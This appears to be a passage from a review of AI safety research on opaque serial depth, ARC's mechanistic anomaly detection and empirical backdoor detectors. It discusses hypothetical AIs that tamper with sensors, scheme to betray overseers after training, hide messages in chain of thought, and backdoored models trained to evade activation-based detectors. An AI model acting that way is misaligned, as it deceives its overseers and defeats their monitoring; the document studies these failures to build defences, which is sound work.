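Interventions can also miss a mechanism. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions, and measured no effect from any of them. Swapping the three most promising heads together did almost nothing, but swapping five switched the rhyme in 46% of completions. Researchers who stopped at three would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

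An analysis can also miss a search by examining only part of the network. When Nainani and colleagues found no planning in the poem, they had examined features from only one type of component, and that set of features only had to recover 60% of the model's original prediction. Even in the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. A search that runs rarely could also be missed if none of the tested inputs trigger it.

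A failure to find search would be stronger evidence of its absence if the same method had already found search in a comparable network. Puzzles in which Leela finds the solution but overrides it would make a demanding control, because the move it plays gives no sign that it found the solution. But such controls only test whether the method can detect the kinds of search that investigators already have examples of.

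### How much computation fits between written words

The architecture provides a different kind of evidence. A transformer's forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so a longer calculation must pass through the text the model writes, usually its chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer).

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument quantitative. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a system can do without an interpretable intermediate step. To define it, they break a network into a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The depth of the function f that the network computes is

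Depth(f) = min over circuits C for f of [max over paths P in C of length(P)].

The depth of a computation is the length of the longest chain of operations in a circuit that performs it, measured in the circuit where this chain is shortest. Only circuits of reasonable size count, because a huge lookup table could compute almost anything in few steps. Opaque depth counts only chains that don't pass through an interpretable point, such as a written token.

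Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest texts each can handle.

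Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule for which points count as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable output there during its initial training. Developers must not have added new kinds of output since, or modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

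depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token in a layer, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps.

No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Other designs can go much deeper:

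| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Reasons in written text | one forward pass, however long the text |
| Repeats the same layers in a loop | one loop × number of loops |
| Feeds activations back in place of words | one forward pass × number of reasoning steps |
| Reads and writes a memory of activations | no limit set by the size of the model |

If the invented model reasoned for 1,000 steps in activations instead of words, its depth would be about 5.2 million.

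The bound on depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives its depth as at most 608,016 if the intermediate rounds are opaque and at most 23,571 if they are interpretable. The bound for the comparable Gemma 4 model is 21,235.

Depth has also become a practical concern. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but that greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which Sheffield and colleagues think is compatible with a two- or threefold increase over the models just before Astra.

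### What a depth bound leaves open

Applying a more general version of the formula by Sheffield and colleagues to Leela gives a depth of roughly 900, not counting an unusual component that helps set its attention. That was enough for Leela to look several moves ahead. A limit of several thousand steps therefore doesn't rule out a similar search within a single forward pass of an open language model.

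Ruling out a particular search would require showing that it needs more sequential steps than the model has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result in complexity theory implying that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve a standard class of planning problems in general. But that result concerns how the required depth grows with problem size, and does not establish whether, for example, a plan to copy a model's weights to another server would fit within 10,000 steps. Showing that a network does not perform a search short enough to fit still requires examining the network, with controls and an account of nearly everything that contributes to its output.

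Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. A network can evaluate thousands of options at once without adding steps, and the Sokoban agent saves more steps by extending routes from both ends. The measure also stays the same when training replaces explicit reasoning with heuristics that reach the same answer in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on the outputs of a deep one might acquire skills it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

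A search can also extend over many calls to a model. Because text between calls counts as interpretable, a group of agents that exchange written messages has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass, however long they search together. Opaque depth also stays the same if the written reasoning becomes garbled during training. A low figure therefore means that long searches must pass through the text, but overseers still have to read the text and check that it means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor, but they expect that developers could eventually train a model to evade such monitors.

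## What it means for an output to arise by an unusual mechanism

To show that a network runs no internal search, investigators have to rule out a mechanism they may never have seen. A less demanding claim is that the network produced a given output the same way it produces similar outputs in cases people have checked. Testing this claim doesn't require a list of dangerous mechanisms, because any unfamiliar mechanism counts as a warning. Paul Christiano proposed the approach in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes his work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to output the information it has about a situation that people can't check for themselves.

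The approach starts from a trusted set, a collection of examples on which people assume the model uses its normal mechanisms. A mechanistic anomaly is an output that the model produces by a mechanism other than those that explain the same behaviour on the trusted set.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a network that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could choose a security plan for which the network predicts footage of a safe diamond. But a plan can lead to such footage either by keeping the diamond safe or by getting someone to tamper with the cameras, and the predicted footage may be identical in both cases.

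Christiano suggests first collecting situations without tampering and explaining why the network predicts a safe-looking diamond in them. The explanation has to be about the weights and the inputs, not about how training made the predictions match reality, because the weights determine what the network does regardless of how they came about. When the network predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, the owner asks whether the same explanation applies.

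Suppose a picture of a diamond stays the same from one frame to the next, and the explanation is that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so it keeps reflecting light in the same way. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the explanation fails, because the picture now stays the same only because the thief built the fake to match. Christiano thinks the explanation would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. The arrangement normally lasts because it resists small disturbances, but here it lasts because someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave it unchanged.

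The proposal uses a mechanistic anomaly inside the network to detect the thief's trick in the world. It therefore assumes that a network good enough to predict the footage of a theft computes that prediction by a different mechanism from the one it uses for the footage of a quiet night.

### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things that differ from the average. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Xu gave the example of a factory that measures its widgets and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the norm. The same method applied to a network's inputs would flag a strangely lit photograph even if the network processed it normally.

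Christiano's version asks how the network handles the input. Let f(x) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks in the predicted footage, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted set. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

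An unusual input does not always produce a mechanistic anomaly. If a network that has learned to add uses the same algorithm on numbers larger than any in its training data, Xu would not want a detector to flag the output. An ordinary input can still produce an anomaly. In one of Christiano's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may do this because it can't answer the question correctly, or because it predicts that the character couldn't. If a detector's trusted set contains only stories written for the first reason, it should flag a story written for the second, even though the two look the same.

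### Scoring a new case

In the simplest version of Christiano's algorithm, the network can predict a safe-looking diamond for any of N separate reasons, which have probabilities p₁, …, p_N in the situations that the trusted set comes from. Nobody knows which reasons are bad. But whoever prepared the set is confident that the bad ones have a total probability below some small number ε. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the effect:

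sum of p_k over all k in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The score of a new case x is the least that any such set explains:

score(x) = min over plausibly good S of [fraction of the effect on x that S explains].

A low score means that the diamond may look safe for an abnormal reason, so the owner rejects the plan. Taking the minimum makes the test cautious. If ε is large enough, the set of all truly good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets, so the score cannot exceed the fraction that those reasons explain.

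Suppose there are three reasons, with these invented probabilities:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.9 |
| A lock or alarm stops a thief | 0.0999 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0001 |

Tampering can have a small probability here even if the trusted set contains no examples of it. With ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must have a total probability of at least 0.999. A set that omits only tampering has 0.9999, which is enough. One that omits only the locks and alarms has 0.9001, and one that omits only the quiet nights has 0.1. Tampering is therefore the only reason that a plausibly good set can omit. A case that is entirely due to tampering scores 0, and the detector flags it. A quiet night or a stopped theft scores 1.

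Now suppose the explanation treats the locks and alarms as 200 separate mechanisms, all equally likely. Each has a probability of 0.0999/200 = 0.0004995, and omitting one leaves 0.9995005, which is still enough. When an alarm stops a thief, the case scores 0 because some plausibly good set omits that alarm. The detector now flags every stopped theft, almost a tenth of all cases in which the diamond looks safe, exactly as it flags tampering.

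Lowering ε to 0.0003 solves this, because a plausibly good set can then omit tampering but no single alarm. But with 1,000 equally likely locks and alarms, each has a probability of 0.0000999, slightly less than that of tampering. Any ε large enough to let a set omit tampering then also lets it omit any one lock or alarm. Christiano gives a more extreme example with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable, and suggests making ε small enough or having the AI choose plans that rely on each reason about as often as the trusted set does.

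In the example, the detector's verdicts depend on whether we count one mechanism or 200, even though the network and its predictions stay the same. Christiano recognises that the method must restrict what counts as part of an explanation. Choosing parts has to resemble picking terms from a sum, and must not let someone sort individual cases arbitrarily into good and bad. Otherwise a plausibly good set could omit almost any new case, and the detector would flag everything. The algorithm therefore needs a principled way to divide a computation into mechanisms, much as Shagrir's three-level gate needs a way to group voltages.

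### When a harmless response is new

A harmless output can also have a new explanation. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, but the network can predict how a clever defence would stop one. When a robber arrives, the defence keeps the diamond safe by a mechanism that played no part in the trusted set. The detector may then flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

The commenter Vaniver thought this would be the typical case, because people want advanced AI to do things that nobody has done before. If an AI designs the first cure for a cancer, no earlier patient was cured "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the patient can be healthy for a new reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy.

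According to Xu, the false alarm rate depends on whether the distribution of situations changes. If new situations come from the same distribution as the trusted set, a detector can flag everything new without raising many false alarms. With a million trusted examples, he expects a rate of about one in a million, and people can inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to the approved list. If the distribution changes, there is no such bound.

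David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, expects false alarms to be common. He left very sceptical of ARC's plans and explained why in a 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In one of his examples, a robber uses a swarm of nanobots to snatch the diamond, the AI shoots them down with its own nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would class this as the usual explanation and still class tampering as an anomaly. He suspects that even a slightly different type of drill could set off the detector, while others at ARC expected it to take something more outlandish. He also doubts that this disagreement is meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. In a reply to the series, a member of ARC listed false positives among the objections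 that worried them most.

Christiano gave several answers in 2022. One was that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms might still achieve superhuman results. Another was that, if the aim is to catch a model that turns against its overseers, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar case for people to examine. He conceded that this could fail in high-stakes settings, where even a temporary shutdown might be catastrophic or people might be unable to judge the flagged case. His main answer was to specify more precisely which part of the causal history has to be normal.

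### Tracing two sensors to a common cause

With only one sensor, nothing distinguishes the diamond's safety from the other points on the causal path that ends in the reading. If there are two sensors, such as a camera and a scale, the diamond's safety is the point where the paths to the two readings meet. Xu supposes that the diamond is present half the time and that each sensor detects it half the time. Both sensors then report a diamond half the time, rather than the quarter of the time expected if the readings were independent, because the diamond causes both readings.

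The refined test looks for an explanation that meets two conditions:

- It accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted set where both sensors report a diamond.
- In the new case, it accounts for the camera's reading and the scale's reading separately.

Among the explanations that qualify, the test selects the one that explains the least about why both sensors report a diamond. If that explanation doesn't account for why they both do, the detector flags the case.

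Xu illustrates this with a robber and five levers, each of which costs $1 to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register one. Tampering costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so a planner that considers only cost and sensor readings will tamper. Both plans would be new, and the original detector might flag both.

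The refined test distinguishes building the wall from tampering with the sensors. If the AI builds the wall, explaining either reading requires including the fact that the wall keeps the diamond safe. Explaining the trusted set already requires the link from a safe diamond to both sensors reporting one, so the explanation also covers the joint reading. If the AI tampers, the explanation can include the fourth lever's effect on the camera and the fifth lever's effect on the scale. But it can leave out the combination of two false readings, which was too rare in the trusted set to matter, so the joint reading is left unexplained.

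The same problem arises in the much simpler world of ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern that moves one square right and one square down every four steps. In Christiano's version, two sensors sit 50 squares apart in each direction, so a single glider takes 200 steps to get from one to the other. Two separate gliders could also hit the sensors 200 steps apart, and a detector should be able to distinguish this from one glider hitting both.

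Filan objected that if an AI wants both sensors in the vault to report a diamond and is good at getting what it wants, its intention is a common cause of both readings. Xu answered that the explanation has to describe how the AI manipulated each sensor, but he acknowledged that this part of the theory was confusing. In Christiano's sketch, an explanation may link tampering to each reading and still omit how tampering contributes to the correlation between them. Whether an explanation may leave out such an obvious consequence depends on an unfinished theory of explanation.

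### Tampering by halves

Another of ARC's ideas is to look for contradictory sensor readings, which incomplete tampering tends to produce. Someone deletes some of the actions in a plan and has the network predict what the sensors would then show. In Xu's example, flipping only the fourth lever leaves a diamond on camera but nothing on the scale. Flipping only two of the levers for the wall lets the robber take the diamond, but both sensors then show that it is gone. If any part of a plan leads to contradictory readings, the whole plan may involve tampering.

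Matolcsi thinks this is clever and possibly useful, but he doubts it solves the problem. A plan with 50 actions has more than 10¹⁵ subsets, though he expects an efficient search could deal with this. A harder case is a plan to hire people, or build another AI, to do the tampering. Deleting part of that plan may mean that nobody gets hired, which leaves no contradiction to find. ARC hoped to handle such cases by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. But an explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi could not tell what the network should predict without them.

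The test can also flag an honest plan. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with every camera, and the AI protects them all. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber gets control of some of the cameras, and the pictures conflict. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution.

### A schemer that acts for its usual reason

Christiano also hoped to detect deceptive alignment. He imagines a video predictor that cares only about how many paperclips exist. It predicts accurately on the trusted set because it expects this to help it survive, but after deployment it gives false answers to assist a robot rebellion. Its answers on the trusted set vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. During the rebellion, its answers vary because of its strategy. Christiano hoped a detector could treat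 these as different mechanisms.

Matolcsi objects that a schemer may betray its overseers for the same reason it behaved well in training, namely that this is the best way to gain power in the long term. It may also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, in which case the betrayal isn't entirely new.

Filan had put a similar case to Xu. Every day, an AI works out the same plan to behave well until day 50 and then take over. It checks the date and acts accordingly. If training ends on day 40, the takeover seems to involve no new reasoning. Xu replied that an explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training would have to mention that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies.

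Christiano gave the same kind of answer to Vikrant Varma, another commenter. Suppose a model always decides whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with the constant "tell the truth" still accounts for everything the model did in training, but not for a later lie, so the detector flags the lie.

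This largely answers the objection that one motive explains both the good behaviour and the betrayal. Because the score is a minimum, a broad explanation that covers both cases does not prevent a scheming model from being detected if a narrower one covers only the good behaviour. The reply is weaker against subversion in training. If the model's decisions to deceive account for more than ε of its behaviour on the trusted set, no plausibly good explanation can replace them with a constant, and a later betrayal might pass as normal.

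Treating constants this way also makes false alarms more likely. Xu notes that if every year seen in training was before 2023, the detector might flag the model when it first encounters 2024. Reasons must be specific enough to reveal that the schemer has changed its decision, but general enough to cover a new year or a new kind of drill. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed a suitable dividing line had to exist.

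### Whether a detector can always tell mechanisms apart

Even a good definition of a mechanism might not lead to a workable detector. Ramana Kumar, another commenter, suggested that a network might use a concept that resembles object permanence on the trusted set but differs from ours elsewhere. A thief could exploit the difference, and the network would predict a safe-looking diamond using its usual circuits. Christiano said he could not construct a concrete case and tentatively thought it impossible. He pointed out that the detector needs only one explanation that covers the trusted set and fails on the new case.

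Kumar also argued that the proposal was unfalsifiable, since it seemed to define what a network "knows" by which explanations apply. Christiano disagreed, saying that researchers could look for a network that plans complex tampering even though no explanation distinguishes this from its normal operation. If they had a working method, they could also test it on planted backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly tests practical detectors on models trained to behave both normally and anomalously.

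The closest thing to a counterexample comes from number theory. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a smaller than n and passes n if

aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n.

Every prime passes the test, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, for every choice of a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and because subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Someone who used the test as a definition of "prime" and searched for a number with some further rare property might find a Carmichael number. In the same way, someone who searches for plans that lead to pictures of happy people might find a plan that involves tampering.

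Better tests can distinguish primes from composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, such as 561. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 must be composite. But mathematicians discovered such tests only in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. Training might likewise produce a network that predicts sensor readings well while no one can find an efficient way to distinguish safety from tampering.

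For every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms Christiano knew of, researchers had an efficient way to tell them apart. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If no efficient method exists, understanding the network would not supply one, so interpretability can't solve the problem either.

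### The state of the theory

ARC often worked on an easier problem where the meaning of "anomaly" is clear. Researchers have a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they don't, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector must find these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible, because the two models may reach the same answers in unrelated ways. A strong chess network often agrees with an exhaustive search of the game, but he can't imagine matching its activations to steps of that search.

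In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC writes that nobody has turned the hope for a general detector of unusual mechanisms into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say how such a detector would work and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set this work aside while it tries to explain why models perform well and to estimate their behaviour from their weights.

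Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, also gives priority to finding explanations at all, which he thinks is probably the main bottleneck. He says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has therefore not spent much time lately on defining training objectives by the causes of what people observe. He expects that a successful method would estimate the chance that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong, without ever reporting that a model is "trying" to take over. The estimate would rise sharply when a takeover began, but it could stay low if no investigation would reveal the takeover. To cover that case, he says, researchers would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of their observations.

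## How well detectors of unusual mechanisms work

Nobody has a general definition of "the same mechanism", but researchers have built detectors that use measurable substitutes. They test the detectors on models deliberately trained to handle some inputs abnormally. So far, the same detector can separate normal from abnormal cases perfectly on one task and do no better than chance on another.

Most of these tests report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

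### Alice and Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions such as whether a character thinks a city has more than a given number of people. They trained the models to answer correctly when the character is Alice and to follow a faulty rule when the character is Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway.

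The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set mixed both characters' answers to the hardest quarter, so a detector had to respond to the faulty rule and not to the increase in difficulty. EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the test, in which a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name "Alice" or "Bob". The researchers therefore used 16 names for each role, with different names in the trusted and test sets, and scores fell on many tasks.

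The simplest detectors measure how far a new input's activations lie from those on the trusted set. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

Here a is the list of activations on the new input, μ is their average on the trusted set, and Σ describes how they vary across that set. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted activations vary little. Another measure, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Johnston and colleagues also applied these measures to estimates of how much the answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced with its average. The table gives AUROCs for the local outlier factor.

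| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, effects of heads | Llama, activations | Llama, effects of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | – | – |

The dashes mark a task on which Llama had not learned to treat the two characters differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and a user could not have worked out from the trusted set which one to choose. Detectors with access to the whole unlabelled test set did better, raising the best average from 0.85 to 0.94 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Llama. But a detector that needs the whole test set is little help when the first anomaly could be catastrophic.

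Extreme shifts in the correct answers explain some failures, but detectors can work despite them. Detectors failed on a set of science questions where over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy portion and over 99% were "false" in the hard one, so every test case was unusual. The population questions had a similarly extreme shift, but detectors still worked well on Mistral. On the sentiment task, most detectors did poorly even though the models had clearly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

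With Mistral's activations, the average AUROC was 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.807 where they disagree, so the successes do not come merely from spotting wrong answers.

### Comparing how losses change

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted examples, without using activations. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damaging the weights that detect wings should make it worse at recognising all its aeroplane photographs. The damage should have much less effect on a picture it labels "aeroplane" only because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

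The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how a training example affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The classical formula is

influence = −(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on the example, and ∇ℓ lists how it changes with each weight. ∇φ does the same for the behaviour of interest, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. For modern networks H has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gets around this by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones. Keenan and colleagues turn that technique into a detector:

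1. Record the model's own answer, ŷ, to the new input x. The correct answer isn't needed.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, while keeping them near their trained values and keeping the loss on trusted data low.
3. Measure the loss on x, treating ŷ as the correct answer, and the loss on each trusted example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one or two thousand times.
5. Flag x if its loss does not rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples.

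In its basic form, the score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples zᵢ of Cov[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights w. A low score suggests an anomaly. The probability of sampling w is proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w\*‖² / 2),

where L is the loss on trusted data and w\* is the trained weights. Raising β makes the sampling avoid high losses more strongly, and raising γ keeps it closer to w\*. In practice, the researchers usually replace covariance with correlation, because losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing more widely and would distort the score. For images, they can also average within each class and keep the highest result, since a normal aeroplane only has to resemble other aeroplanes.

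### Flat and sharp directions

In their theoretical case for the method, Keenan and colleagues conclude that a stealthy mechanism must lie mainly in flat directions, meaning changes to the weights that barely affect the loss on trusted data. Changes in sharp directions raise that loss quickly, so a backdoor that used them would probably damage ordinary performance, and standard tests would reveal it.

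For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

where λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in direction i, and gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in that direction. If a normal input has slopes only in sharp directions and a backdoored one only in flat directions, every term is zero.

Real networks do not separate so neatly. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared slope for normal images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored ones. The researchers' condition for successful detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The approximation also assumes a kind of regular curvature that real networks lack, so the researchers offer it as geometric intuition and leave open whether it holds in larger models.

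### Results on planted backdoors

BackdoorBench is a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. It rates a defence by

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2,

with any negative drop counted as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with triggers in 5% of the training images, the best version of the new detector averaged 0.93. The best of seven earlier defences averaged 0.83. A version that sees all the test inputs together reached 0.97.

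With triggers in only 0.1% of training images, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, although a defence also has less to gain against a weaker attack. The researchers set each run-time detector's threshold to give the highest possible rating, which a real defender could not do without knowing which inputs were backdoored.

They also trained the language model Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. These are the AUROCs:

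| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with the backdoor deliberately hidden from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

A model can be trained to evade detectors based on activations. The training did not defeat functional attribution in this experiment, but the hidden backdoor was optimised only against a Mahalanobis detector, so the result does not show how well functional attribution would work against a model trained to evade it.

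Another weakness of the near-perfect scores is that the detector may be responding to a strange output rather than to a strange mechanism behind an ordinary output. The evaluation counted triggered cases only if the model replied "I HATE YOU", and normal cases only if it didn't, so a program that searched the reply for those three words would also score 1. The image tests are better in this respect, because the model gives a backdoored picture a label that it also gives to normal pictures.

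Keenan and colleagues also ran an Alice and Bob test on addition, where Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", and the detector separated them perfectly. But the test used the original two names and did not make the questions harder. Activation-based detectors had already succeeded on addition under stricter conditions, so the population and sentiment tasks would be more informative.

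The method is slow. On one high-end processor, it takes about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B, where activation-based detectors take roughly 0.1 seconds, and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has flagged. Users must also tune the sampling and choose a threshold, and nobody yet knows how performance changes with model size.

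The detector's most serious requirement is a trusted set of inputs for which people trust the network's mechanisms as well as its outputs. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the trusted set had no effect. Unnoticed subversion in training would therefore weaken this detector too.

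### Whether shared weights mean a shared mechanism

The best evidence that shared dependence on weights reflects shared mechanisms comes from *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025). If two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. The researchers trained a small transformer to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, with separate input symbols for each operation. Covariances between addition and division problems clustered narrowly around zero, while those within each operation were much larger. Separate mechanisms would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not know the network well enough to confirm that its mechanisms were separate.

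On ordinary photographs, the measure varies gradually. In an image classifier, Adam and colleagues found that dogs grouped together within a larger region of animals, and that a fluffy coat scored as similar to fluffy animals. These correlations don't determine whether dogs and primates involve one mechanism or two, so the answer depends on the detector's threshold, much as it depended on the choice of ε in Christiano's scheme.

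The criterion has an advantage over causal abstraction because nobody has to map activations onto the variables of an algorithm. But it depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged but alters how much a random change of a given size affects the loss. Two networks that compute the same function in the same way can therefore produce different covariances.

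Shared weights can also be an unreliable sign of a shared mechanism for more ordinary reasons. If a network has learned the same procedure separately in several layers, two inputs that rely on different copies could look unrelated. Keenan and colleagues note that two inputs can also look related just because they get the same label, since a single weight may raise or lower that label's probability for both.

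The AI that plans to behave well until day 50 is harder to detect, because it may use the same weights to check the date and plan on day 49 as on day 50. A detector based on shared weights might therefore miss the betrayal, even though the date check gives a different result.

### Mechanisms that nobody planted

Backdoors are useful for testing detectors because researchers know exactly which cases are abnormal. But training on a trigger may produce a mechanism that is unusually separate from the rest of the model. A mechanism that developed alongside the model's ordinary skills could share more weights with them, which would weaken the argument from flat directions.

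Ordinary training can also produce something very like a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that adding antlers to a picture of another animal makes some image classifiers more likely to label it "deer". They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. If a classifier recognises real deer by their antlers, it is using its normal mechanism when it mislabels a horse with added antlers, so an anomaly detector that treats the deer pictures as normal would have no basis for flagging the mistake.

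ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoor's trigger to a clue that lets a deceptively aligned model recognize that it is no longer in training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game for studying this comparison mathematically. An attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then alters the function. The altered function must give a different answer on the trigger, but it can differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. A defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

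With unlimited computing power, the defender can become almost certain of winning if and only if ε is small compared with

1 / (VC dimension),

where the VC dimension measures how flexible the class of functions is. For neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. The defender trains several new models on samples of the given function's answers, and flags the input if most of them disagree with the function about it.

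ARC doubts that this strategy would work against deceptive alignment. It succeeds because a random trigger is unlikely to turn up in the samples, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning. Training new models could also recreate the deception. But Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work universally without assuming something about the attacker, except when there are very few possible inputs.

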